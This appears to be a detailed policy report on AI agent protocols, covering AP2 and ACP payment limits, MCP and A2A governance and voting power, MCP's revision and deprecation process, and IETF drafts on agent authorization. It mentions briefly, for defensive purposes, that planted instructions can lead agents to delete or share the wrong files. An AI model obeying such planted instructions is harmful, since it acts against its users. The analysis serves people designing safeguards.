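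There is little evidence of how much people use the mandates. Eco counts 60 organisations behind AP2's launch, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes joint work by Google Cloud and PayPal, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of purchases made with the mandates. Even Google's shopping pages describe AP2 as an optional addition to the Universal Commerce Protocol, for merchants that want agents to buy while the user is away.

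### A payment token without a signed mandate

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, at first for purchases inside ChatGPT. It uses a simpler object, a delegated payment token. In the launch version, the user chose a product and confirmed the purchase in the chat. OpenAI then sent the user's card details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance" that specified the maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The provider returned a token, which OpenAI passed to the merchant.

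For the €280 ticket, the allowance might name the airline, set a maximum of €280 and expire after 15 minutes. If the airline tried to charge €320, or another shop tried to use the token, the payment provider should refuse the payment. The airline would never need the user's card number.

The ACP token restricts the charge about as tightly as an AP2 mandate, but it gives the merchant less evidence. An airline using AP2 can examine a signed statement of the purchase conditions. Under the launch version of ACP, it relied on OpenAI's report that the user had confirmed and on the payment provider to enforce the allowance. That arrangement is easier to build and reasonable when the user has just pressed a button, but it would be weaker evidence for a purchase made three days later, while the user was asleep.

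Both are far more specific than the permission an agent gets for a shared drive:

| Limit | files:write scope in MCP | AP2 open mandates | ACP token at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much | No standard field | A budget | A maximum amount |
| With whom | The server that accepts the token | Merchants, if the mandate includes such a condition | One merchant |
| Until when | The token expires, but the client may renew it | Expiry time, as short as the job allows (recommended) | Expiry time |
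| How often | Any number of calls | One successful purchase | One purchase |
| Who checks | The drive's server | The merchant and payment companies | The payment provider |

### Why payments got precise limits

One explanation is that the law and card network rules already determine who pays for fraud. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the networks' rules divide most of the rest between banks and merchants. A company that expects to pay for a fraudulent purchase has a reason to demand proof that the customer authorised it. A cloud storage company has less reason to demand proof, because it usually loses nothing when an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a contract.

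AP2's documentation says the protocol was created partly because it is unclear whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the card issuer should pay for an agent's mistake. If a user tells her assistant to buy a ticket and it buys the wrong one, the purchase isn't obviously unauthorised. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use to settle such questions, but its specification doesn't cover how disputes are handled.

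PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that Google also released an extension connecting AP2 to x402, a standard for crypto payments. These payments generally have no card issuer to refund the buyer. Precise limits therefore don't require settled rules on fraud, and such rules aren't enough to produce them either. European data protection law can make a company pay for leaking personal data, but neither MCP nor A2A has a standard mandate for sharing a file.

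A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Banks and card networks already knew what fraud cost them and could refuse transactions that lacked good evidence. They had reason to want protection from a new kind of loss even without a settled rule for agents.

Spending is also unusually easy to limit. Nearly every purchase has an amount, a currency, a seller and a time, and merchants already record them. A request to tidy up a shared drive has no comparable set of details, and an agent limited to 20 deletions could still delete the 20 most important files.

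This explains why there is no limit on vague jobs, but not why there is none on simple ones. The standard for Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that carries more detail than a scope, includes examples of a €45 payment to one merchant and write access to one file. A user could in principle authorise her agent to share the folder "Accounts 2026" with her accountant's email address, once, before Friday. The drive's server could check each of these conditions with ordinary code, so if a planted instruction led the agent to share the folder with someone else, the server would refuse. But drive companies would first have to agree on how to describe a folder and a recipient, and they have had less reason to agree on a format than the companies that pay for card fraud.

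## Who decides what the protocols say

Eight people vote on changes to MCP's specification. Adding a standard way to let an agent share one folder with one accountant, for example, would need support from more than half of them. Two of the eight, the Lead Maintainers, work for Anthropic, and either could veto the change even if a majority supported it. The Linux Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A, but power over A2A is spread more evenly, with one vote for each of eight companies.

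### Maintainers, Core Maintainers and Leads

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance page sets out three ranks. Maintainers each look after one part of the project, such as a code library, and settle most questions about it themselves. Core Maintainers decide what goes into the specification and can overrule Maintainers by majority vote. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by either group, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. MCP gives them the title "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an open-source term for this kind of leader.

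Under Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder*, Leads keep their role until they leave, and nobody can work their way up to it. The same document says that Leads act only on contested governance decisions or when the Core Maintainers can't reach a decision. Read strictly, that would stop Leads from vetoing a technical change that most Core Maintainers supported. But under the governance page, the veto has no such limit, and Leads are only expected to explain their reasoning in public.

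The Model Context Protocol's Core Maintainers decide on each proposal, but until late November 2026 the rules didn't say how many votes a proposal needed. A new version of the *SEP Guidelines* now requires more than half of all Core Maintainers, including the Leads, to vote in favour during a recorded vote that stays open for seven days. Abstentions and absences don't count as support. A proposal fails if more than half vote against it, and returns to draft if neither side gets more than half.

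### Who the eight are

The project's list of maintainers doesn't include employers, so most of the employers below come from announcements. Delimarsky's and Liguori's come from Model Context Protocol's April 2026 announcement of their new roles, Soria Parra's, Carleton's and Cooper's from Nalley (2026), *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, and Alexander's from Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*.

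| Person | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | Amazon Web Services |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Probably Microsoft |
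| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Probably Google |

The last two entries are less certain than the rest, and any of the eight may have changed jobs since. If the table is right, Anthropic's staff have half the votes.

Seats belong to individuals, and no company has a right to one. Soria Parra (2025), in *Model Context Protocol Governance*, gave three reasons for this: to put the protocol ahead of corporate interests, to prevent any one organisation from capturing the project, and to keep experienced people when they change jobs. If Delimarsky went back to Microsoft, where he used to work, he would keep his veto, and Anthropic would have no right to replace him. But the rule is a weak protection against capture because it doesn't limit how many seats one company's employees can hold.

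### How the rules themselves can change

Amendments to the governance rules follow a stricter procedure, set out in proposal SEP-2085, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025). Soria Parra opened the proposal four days before Anthropic announced that it was giving MCP away. Only a Lead Maintainer may propose an amendment, in writing, with reasons and the exact new wording. After at least five days for comment, two thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve it in a recorded vote.

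Soria Parra considered letting any maintainer propose amendments, but thought this could make the project unstable. He also rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive, arguing that five days would include at least one cycle of Core Maintainer meetings. But the group meets every two weeks, so a five-day period could fall entirely between two meetings.

Soria Parra planned to add this procedure to the governance page, but in November 2026 the page had no amendment clause. The procedure still appears to be in force. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists SEP-2085 as final, and the 25 November version of the *SEP Guidelines* refers anyone who wants to amend the governance document to that proposal. The other half of SEP-2085, on replacing a Lead, is in the *Contributor Ladder*.

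With the current eight people, the votes work out like this:

| Decision | Voters | Votes needed to pass | Votes withheld that would block it | Votes held by Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance amendment | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Governance amendment, if Leads can't vote | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last row applies if "all Core Maintainers" in SEP-2085 excludes the Leads. The governance page places Leads inside the Core Maintainer group, so the better reading includes them, which gives eight voters.

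Anthropic's staff can't pass an amendment alone on either reading, because they need two votes from other companies. They can easily block one, since four of them vote and blocking takes only three votes, and a Lead could use the veto in any case. The Leads can also decline to propose an amendment, so even if the other six all wanted to abolish the veto, they couldn't put it to a vote.

The four people from other companies can also block amendments, which gives them some protection against changes that favour Anthropic. The group is evenly split, so neither half can pass an ordinary proposal without a vote from the other. This even split is recent. Model Context Protocol's earlier list also included Nick Aldridge, and with nine voters, the five from outside Anthropic could have passed a proposal under the new rule if no Lead vetoed it.

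The Leads can also change who votes, since they may appoint Core Maintainers directly. Appointing one more colleague from Anthropic would give the company's staff five votes out of nine, enough to pass an ordinary proposal. Appointing four would give them eight out of twelve, the two thirds they need for an amendment. Removing two of the outsiders would also give them two thirds, with four votes out of six. An appointment needs only a suitable candidate, but a removal might need a reason, since the *Contributor Ladder* lists misconduct and long inactivity as grounds for taking away a role.

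Packing the group like this would be obvious, and other companies would probably object loudly. The one formal outside check is that LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, must also approve governance changes. It doesn't have to approve appointments or vetoes.

If one Lead leaves, the other chooses the replacement. If both leave before there's a successor, the remaining Core Maintainers choose one by majority vote within 30 days. Four of the current six work outside Anthropic, so the Core Maintainers could give the top role to someone outside the company without the Leads' agreement, but only if both Leads left at about the same time.

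### What the Linux Foundation took over

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, handing over mostly the legal and financial side. LF Projects became MCP's legal home, and its policies now cover the use of MCP's trademarks. As Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains, the Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board decides on budgets, strategic investments, member recruitment and new projects. MCP kept "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily work.

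The maintainers, their vetoes and the proposal process all stayed the same after Anthropic donated the protocol. The project wrote that "for MCP little changes", and Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that the governance model would "remain unchanged".

The transfer still matters to companies that build on MCP. Before the transfer, a rival of Anthropic might have worried that Anthropic would someday use the trademark against it or stop supporting the project. That is much less likely now that the Linux Foundation holds the name and is the project's legal home. But a company that wants MCP to require a confirmation prompt before deletions has to persuade the same maintainers as before.

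### The foundation's board

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells membership in tiers. These are the Agentic AI Foundation's listed dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Place on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with a limit of eight members | One guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat shared by the whole tier |
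| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | No seat among the listed benefits |
| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No seat and no vote |

All eight Platinum places are taken. The founding eight were Anthropic, OpenAI, Block, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Gold members share one board seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify took in January 2026. David Nalley of Amazon became chair in February, and he names 18 companies among the new Gold members that month, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. Each Gold member therefore pays more than half the Platinum price for a small share of one seat.

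The board also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for projects that want to join, reviews their applications, and holds meetings that anyone can watch. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* says the committee approves new projects, but according to the MCP announcement, the board does. Anthropic has one of at least eight votes in either body.

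Members of every tier can join the foundation's working groups, which write proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. Seven groups started in early 2026, on subjects such as identity, security and agentic commerce. But *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), published on the foundation's own site in June 2026, acknowledged that the route to contributing had "stayed foggy" for many members.

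None of these memberships includes a vote on MCP's specification. The AAIF is fairly balanced among large companies, but it doesn't decide what MCP requires. Google's $350,000 membership gives it a say in the foundation's budget. But Google needs one of its engineers to be a Core Maintainer to affect, for example, whether a client must show a tool's inputs, and the Leads decide who gets that role.

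### A2A's eight company seats

Unlike MCP, A2A gives companies the seats on its governing body. Its Technical Steering Committee has eight seats, held by Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Under A2A's governance rules, each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time.

Most decisions at a meeting require half of the eight members to be present and a majority of those attending to agree, so if only four companies attend, three can decide. Votes held outside a meeting need five of the eight. Google invented A2A, but it has only one vote, and the rules don't give it a veto. A2A's *Extension and Binding Governance* applies the same meeting rule to official extensions.

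These seats were for a "startup phase". The committee is supposed to choose a permanent arrangement, such as elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began or at another time it chooses. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, so the 18 months end around December 2026.

A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in August 2026 doesn't seem to have changed how the protocol is governed. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* describes a move from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to its specialist body for agents. The AAIF announced no new governance rules with the move, and Forkast reports that A2A and MCP keep separate technical committees.

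The whole set of protocols is now governed in the same place but under different voting rules, although the foundation announced that it was also governed "in the same way". Google would still have one vote on A2A if it hired three more of the protocol's engineers from rival companies, but votes on MCP belong to individuals, so hiring Nick Cooper from OpenAI would give Anthropic's staff five of the eight.

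### Whether MCP is neutral

The case that MCP is neutral starts with its licence. New contributions to the specification come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the text and build commercial products on it. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so no single company owns the whole specification. Published versions stay free to use, whatever the Leads decide later.

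This also lets anyone fork MCP, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. If the Leads started using their vetoes to help Claude, then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could publish their own version under another name and support it in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Many developers would have to follow. That possibility probably restrains the Leads more than any voting rule does. Forking is much less useful to a small drive company, because it couldn't get any major client to support its version.

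The Model Context Protocol project also works largely in public. According to its *Contributing to MCP*, anyone can attend and speak at meetings, open issues and comment on proposals. Under the project's rules, when a dispute within a working group reaches the Core Maintainers, the person who settles it should not share an employer with anyone involved.

The project has become less open in some ways. When the Model Context Protocol introduced its governance model in 2025, anyone could start a proposal by opening an issue, and the project promised that meeting notes and decisions would "always be public". The current governance page says that notes on proposals "should" be public. Only members of the project's GitHub organisation can now open a pull request (a request to merge a change) on the specification, and becoming a member takes two to three months of regular participation. Others can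 ask a member to open one for them.

A proposal also needs a sponsor, which is a working group or occasionally the Core Maintainers. If no group covers the subject, the Model Context Protocol's rules require two Core Maintainers or one Lead to back the creation of a new group. Popular projects often need filters like these to handle the number of proposals, but the filters also let the existing leadership keep an unwelcome idea from reaching a vote.

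The case that Anthropic is still in control rests mainly on the Leads. Two of its employees can veto any change, choose the other voters, choose their own successors and block any amendment to these powers. The proposal that created the *Contributor Ladder* (Model Context Protocol, SEP-2148) said the project needed ways to prevent "organizational capture". Yet it also made Lead a lifetime role reserved for the founders, who came from Anthropic, and for their successors.

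Anthropic as a company has no vote, and the project expects its maintainers to put MCP ahead of their employers. Soria Parra might well veto something that Anthropic wanted, but he would be opposing the company that pays his salary. A2A's representatives face the same pressure from their employers, but none of them can veto what the other seven support.

"Neutral" describes MCP's licence and legal home fairly, but its final authority poorly. The licence may well matter more to a company deciding whether to build on MCP, because the company can keep using the current version whatever happens. But someone who wants the specification to require human approval should be more concerned with the veto, because the rules that clients follow come from new versions.

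### Decisions that might test it

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a Lead overruling most of the Core Maintainers, which would be the clearest test of who decides. The lack of one is only weak evidence that they agree, because people may not bring a proposal that they expect a Lead to veto.

MCP gained a new Lead in April 2026, four months after the project was donated to a neutral foundation. Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's other founder and a former Lead, now has emeritus status, so Soria Parra presumably made the choice alone, as the succession rule allows. He chose Delimarsky, another Anthropic employee. The choice was easy to defend on merit, since Delimarsky had co-written the authorisation rules and led the November 2025 release. Liguori of Amazon joined the Core Maintainers at the same time. Still, if the project had wanted to show that Anthropic no longer controlled it, the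 obvious way was to pick a Lead from another company.

Nalley offers MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat, as evidence for the other side. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and Nalley says that MCP's move to neutral governance made this possible. But the proposal dates from 21 November 2025, 18 days before the transfer, so the two companies had probably started working together already. They may have known that the transfer was coming, in which case Nalley would be partly right. The extension is better evidence that Anthropic will work with its closest competitor on MCP when both benefit.

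The Model Context Protocol's decision to start removing old features suggests that its maintainers listen to companies with a major MCP client, whether or not those companies have a veto. According to the proposal for a deprecation policy, "large implementers" complained at a maintainer meeting in New York that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". The Core Maintainers agreed in April 2026 to create a formal process for removing features, and soon used it to retire three, including sampling. The proposal doesn't name the companies that complained, and Anthropic may have been one of them. If it was, this case can't be used to separate Anthropic's influence from that of large companies in general.

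The richer tool labels that GitHub and OpenAI have proposed may be a better test. If the Core Maintainers accepted them and a Lead refused, the Lead would have to explain why in public. The new voting rules should also help, since they require the sponsor to publish the tally for each proposal.

### People without a vote

Suppose a user types "tidy up" and an MCP client deletes a contract her colleague wrote from the firm's shared drive without asking. The user, her colleague and their employer have no vote on whether MCP should have required the client to ask first. The drive company has no vote either, unless one of its engineers becomes a Core Maintainer. The developers of the thousands of small servers that MCP depends on are in the same position.

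All of them are allowed to attend meetings and comment, but this takes time and technical knowledge, and much of the discussion happens on Discord. A Microsoft engineer can take part during working hours, but an office manager who has just lost a contract is unlikely to join a working group on tool annotations.

Organisations that might speak for the public have also joined the AAIF, but mostly without power. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the 12 Associate members the AAIF added in spring 2026 included the consumer group Consumer Reports, the government of New South Wales, the US Army and several universities. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) presents them as a sign of growing institutional adoption. Associate members can join and propose working groups, but they can't vote or sit on the board. Consumer Reports is probably the closest to a representative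 of ordinary users, but even a board seat wouldn't give it a vote on when a client must ask users for permission.

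## How a revision reaches agents in use

A vote by the Core Maintainers doesn't immediately change what agents do. If they agreed that a client MUST ask the user before running a tool labelled destructive, the project would still have to publish a revision with that rule, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot would have to build the confirmation prompt. Somebody can stop, delay or alter the rule at each step.

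### From proposal to final text

According to *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), each Working Group now sorts the proposals in its own area. If a group agrees to sponsor a proposal, one of its members submits it to a review queue. Under the current Model Context Protocol guidelines, release managers schedule the reviews. For the next revision, the release managers are the two Leads and Luca Chang, who co-wrote MCP's system for long-running tasks. They can't reject a proposal in that role, but a late review could make it miss a release. The Core Maintainers then vote on the proposal.

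After a proposal is accepted, its author must still add the exact wording and message definitions. Under the guidelines that the Model Context Protocol used before November, someone also had to complete a working implementation. If the change affects behaviour that other software can observe, the proposal can't become final without a conformance test, which is an automated check that a program follows the rule.

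The Model Context Protocol project locked the candidate for the July 2026 revision on 21 May, giving developers almost ten weeks to try it before the final text came out on 28 July. For the previous revision, the project's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) promised 14 days, but the project published the candidate three days late and kept the release date, leaving 11. The longer test in 2026 was sensible because the new revision was incompatible with the old way of connecting.

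The lock probably didn't stop every substantive change. When the Model Context Protocol project announced the candidate in May, it described improvements to dynamic client registration and didn't mention deprecating it. A week before the release, Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, listed dynamic client registration among the proposed deprecations. The project's final changelog cites an ordinary pull request for the deprecation, although project policy requires a SEP for each one.

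The next MCP revisions will be released on the last Tuesday of March and September, under the schedule in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026). Every proposal must be final two and a half months before the release. During the last month, the Core Maintainers will allow only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects, and must approve each by a full vote. For the revision due on 30 March 2027, the proposal deadline falls around mid-January. A new consent rule that missed it would have to wait until the 28 September release.

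### Official libraries and their grades

Developers who use one of MCP's official libraries get much of a new revision by upgrading the library. The project grades these libraries by tier. A Tier 1 library must pass every conformance test and a Tier 2 library must pass 80% of them, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that made the tests compulsory. Tier 1 libraries must also support new revisions promptly, and the project can demote one that persistently fails to warn developers about deprecated features.

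On 28 July, the four Tier 1 libraries (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) all supported the new revision, and the Rust library supported it in beta. The Ruby library was not promoted to Tier 1 until 30 October, according to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). If a library team is slow, its users may have to wait, but under the new calendar the project will note the gap and publish the revision anyway.

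These grades apply to libraries, not to finished products. A company can use a library with a perfect score to build a client that runs delete_file without asking the user to confirm.

### What each revision changed

Four revisions have followed the original protocol, and July's was still the latest at the end of November 2026.

| Revision | What changed in what agents and servers may do | What changed in how permission works |
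|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Clients get a new way to connect to remote servers, which replaces the original one, and servers can label their tools | The first authorisation rules, which recommend dynamic registration |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers can return structured results | Servers can ask the user questions through the client |
| 25 November 2025 | Servers can run long jobs as experimental "tasks" | Servers can ask through a web page or pre-fill a form, and clients can register with a metadata document |
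| 28 July 2026 | Tasks move to an optional extension, and Roots and Sampling become deprecated | Servers return a question and the client repeats the call, clients must check a returned issuer, and step-up requests keep earlier scopes |

None of the four revisions requires that a person be able to deny tool calls, which remains a recommendation. The next revision may deal more with agents whose users are absent. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe today's authorisation as built around a person approving access in a browser. Their roadmap includes a standard way for servers to recognise agents that run on their own in the cloud, or that pass narrower authority to other agents.

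### The case of Roots

A client uses the Roots feature to specify which folders a server should work in. A user might open her Invoices folder in a coding tool, and the tool would send the folder's address to a local file server. The server could then look there first instead of searching the whole laptop.

The list never restricted anything, because servers weren't required to follow it. A local server can normally open any file the user can, so only its own code or a sandbox around it could keep it inside the Invoices folder. A user who saw a folder setting in her client might reasonably have thought that it limited the server's access.

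On 14 April 2026, Kurtis Van Gent, one of the Core Maintainers, proposed retiring Roots, along with Sampling (which lets a server request text from the client's model) and Logging. He both wrote and sponsored the proposal, though the idea came from a meeting of core contributors. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that few clients supported Roots and few servers relied on it. Roots also revealed information about users' folders to servers without giving users any control in return. *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, a developer's notes on the discussion, adds that clients already have their own file permissions.

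The claim of low use is plausible, but little data supports it. Van Gent cited a table showing which clients supported the feature, and the project has no shared way to measure use, according to Model Context Protocol.

He suggested that servers take folder locations from tool inputs, resource addresses or their own settings, all of which he considered more explicit than Roots. But these options don't protect the user equally. The model usually fills in a tool's inputs, so planted text can mislead it into naming the wrong folder. A folder that the user or her employer sets in advance is safer, provided the server refuses every path outside it, but less convenient, because someone has to change the setting whenever she moves to another project.

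The removal of Sampling drew the sharper objection. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a review of the changes for developers, points out that Sampling let a server use the client's model without its own key or a bill for tokens. Server developers will now have to pay for a model. Van Gent counts the removal as a security gain, since a malicious server could use Sampling to plant instructions or extract data. That seems right for the client. But a server that calls its own model no longer goes through the client, so the user loses any approval step there.

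Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, described Van Gent's plan and the proposal to make MCP stateless as together the most significant change of scope since launch. Even so, the deprecations went from filing to a locked candidate in just over five weeks, probably in part because nobody had to build anything new to agree to them.

### A year's notice, with gaps

The July revision also introduced a general policy for retiring features. The project previously had no fixed notice period. For example, it added support for batching messages in March 2025 and removed it three months later without deprecating it first.

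Under the Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, a feature is Active, Deprecated or Removed. It must normally stay Deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it so. Any replacement the project names must be active by then. The Core Maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days if no other fix is available and either attackers are exploiting a flaw or a security advisory has been published. They can also leave a feature in place for much longer, or restore it through a new SEP.

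For Roots, the twelve months end on 28 July 2027, so the March 2027 revision must keep it. The first scheduled revision that could drop it is due on 28 September 2027. In May the project announced that removal would need a separate SEP, but the final policy lets the Core Maintainers remove a deprecated feature without one.

In the proposal, Van Gent promised that Roots would remain "fully functional" during this period, including the message a client sends when the user changes folders. The July revision removed that message immediately. According to *Deprecated features*, in Model Context Protocol's guide to the Python library, the old way of requesting the folder list also fails on a connection that uses the new revision, because servers can no longer initiate requests to the client. A server can still request the list by returning a request for it during a tool call. Roots therefore remains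 available, but developers who upgrade have to rewrite code for a feature that the project wants them to stop using.

Deprecation notices can also fail to reach developers. The project hasn't settled how long Tier 1 libraries must support each revision. A developer who rarely upgrades could jump from a library version that predates the notice to one that no longer has the feature.

The policy covers rules of behaviour as well as messages. Read literally, it would require a SEP and a year's notice to remove a consent rule, though adding a stricter one requires no such wait.

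### Optional extensions

Some changes never enter the core specification and are instead published as extensions, which are optional additions with their own maintainers and version numbers. An extension works only if the client and server both declare support for it. If only one does, it must behave as though the extension didn't exist. Any client maker can therefore keep an extension from its users by not supporting it.

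The arrangement lets developers try a feature before everyone has to support it. The Tasks feature entered the core specification as an experiment in November 2025, needed a redesign after companies used it, and became an extension in July. Soria Parra and Delimarsky want to develop it further so that it can return to the core.

Model Context Protocol described a draft extension for file transfers in November 2026. Under the draft, the client gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy applies. This rule is clearer than the core specification's recommendation about sensitive operations, but it would bind only clients that choose to support the extension. A client that moved files by an older method could continue to do so without asking.

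### Which revision agents are using

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many clients, servers or tool calls use the July revision. The project's download figures combine old and new versions of its libraries. The count of more than 1.2 billion monthly tool calls through Claude dates from early 2026, before the revision existed. Client makers and hosting companies could probably produce a better figure from their records, because every request under the new revision includes its version number.

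The available evidence is about which companies support the new revision. Cloudflare and Amazon, which host servers for other companies, offered it on release day, while Anthropic was still rolling it out across its products. Hosting support lets customers run servers that use the revision, but customers have to write those servers or upgrade their existing ones.

Old versions will probably remain in use for years. The project deprecated MCP's original method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, but it was still in the July 2026 specification. The Python library has a legacy mode for servers that use earlier revisions. Even after a feature is removed from the specification, libraries can keep it in releases that support an older revision. A drive company with a working server therefore has no deadline to upgrade it unless the major clients stop supporting the revision it uses.

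This matters for security fixes too, because some of them, such as the issuer check, work only once both sides have upgraded.

### Whether a stricter consent rule would spread as fast

A library's maintainers can write the issuer check once, and clients built on the library can get it by upgrading. A consent prompt is harder to distribute this way. The library can pass a question to the client, but the client's maker has to design the screen and decide what it shows.

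The conformance tests would not help much either. The proposal that requires them exempts rules with "no observable protocol behavior". A server receives the same delete_file call whether or not the user approved it, so a rule about approval would probably be exempt. The rule could then become final sooner, without a test, but there would be no standard way to find clients that ignored it.

Companies also have less reason to adopt a compulsory prompt than the stateless design in the July revision, which saves them work by letting them run servers on ordinary web infrastructure. A compulsory prompt adds clicks, and a client maker that complied might fear losing users to one that didn't. Sampling's history supports this concern. Van Gent attributed its low adoption partly to the complexity of building it, and he listed human approval among the requirements that made it complex.

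By a rough comparison, Anthropic brought MCP Apps, the extension for forms and charts, to Claude faster than elicitation. MCP Apps was proposed in November 2025 and working in Claude by July 2026, at most eight months later. Elicitation entered the specification in June 2025, and ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026) reports that Anthropic made it generally available in Claude and Claude Code on 24 November 2026, 17 months later, with business plans still to follow. The original design of elicitation was awkward for many remote servers, so reluctance to ask users may not explain the difference. The redesign came in July 2026, four months before general availability.

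That redesign suggests that a consent rule might spread faster if the same revision also makes servers easier to run. Model Context Protocol quotes Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, as welcoming elicitation because his company can now offer it at large scale. Like Supabase, Honeycomb gained both an easier way to ask users and servers that are easier to run.

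A rule for clients can reach users faster than a change that thousands of server developers must make, because a few companies produce the most widely used clients. Some of those companies' employees also vote on the specification. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all wanted a prompt before destructive calls, most users could have it within a few product updates, even if no drive company upgraded its server. Developers of autonomous agents, who regard prompts as friction, would probably be the slowest to adopt it, and their users are the least likely to be watching when delete_file runs.

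## What standards bodies and governments can change

Most of the sign-in procedure that protects the shared drive comes from outside specifications, mainly those of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's basic technical standards. Model Context Protocol describes its authorisation rules as "a selected subset" of the features in those specifications. The IETF can therefore improve the parts that MCP uses, but MCP's maintainers decide which parts to use and when to replace them.

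### What MCP takes and what it leaves out

Some of the standards that MCP relies on are unfinished. For example, MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Version 16 of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) came out on 2 September. The draft status is less of a concern because OAuth 2.1 mostly combines OAuth 2.0 with established security practices.

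The specification for the metadata documents that are replacing dynamic registration is changing faster. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) reached version 03 on 2 November, but MCP's rules still cited version 00 at the end of October. The text had 14 pages in March, according to the IETF working group's list of drafts, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, and at least 29 in November. Version 03 forbids a client to build its file from untrusted input, such as words in the web address used to request it. Otherwise, an attacker might get an honest company's website to return a file containing the attacker's own return address. Citing a fixed version gives developers a stable target, but those who follow only that version will miss later corrections.

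MCP can also omit a finished standard. Rich Authorization Requests, which could let a user permit the sharing of one folder with one accountant, became an IETF standard in 2023, but MCP's authorisation rules don't use them. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the sign-in standard that many identity providers use, has a system called Shared Signals for telling other services that someone's access has ended. MCP doesn't require this system either, though it could shorten the hours in which a dismissed employee's agent can still read company documents.

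### Moving approval out of the client

The IETF draft with the most to offer on consent is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon and Okta. It addresses the main weakness of MCP's approval prompts, which is that no other program can check whether the client showed one. Under the draft, an agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". The authorization server has to record the user's approval. For the shared drive, this might work as follows:

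1. The agent wants to delete three files, and its token doesn't allow deletion. The client requests permission from the drive's authorization server.
2. The authorization server sends a notification to the user's phone.
3. She approves the request there, and the authorization server issues a token.
4. The client calls delete_file, and the drive's server checks the token.

If the client skips the question, it gets no token, so the deletion fails. A dishonest client also can't answer "yes" for the user, because the question never passes through the client.

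The draft's method also needs narrower permissions, because a new token with an ordinary files:write scope would permit deletions she never saw. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol for these notifications fits poorly when an agent needs an answer in the middle of a job. They also leave out a step that causes much of the trouble, which is turning an instruction such as "tidy up" into a list of permissions.

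The draft also would not bind anyone as it stands, because its intended status is informational, so it describes good practice without setting a standard. The IETF's group on identity for automated programs, known as WIMSE, has since adopted the work and replaced it with a draft of its own, according to the September record for Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may change a great deal before anyone approves it.

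### Too many proposals for delegation

The IETF's OAuth working group also took on agents in mid-2026. Its new charter, set out in IETF's *WG Review* (2026), includes authorisation for agents that act for users across several organisations, but sets no date for that work. The charter does set a target of December 2026 for sending OAuth 2.1 and Transaction Tokens to the IETF's steering group for approval. Transaction Tokens would let an airline swap an incoming token for one tied to a single booking, so that a program inside the airline couldn't reuse it with a higher price.

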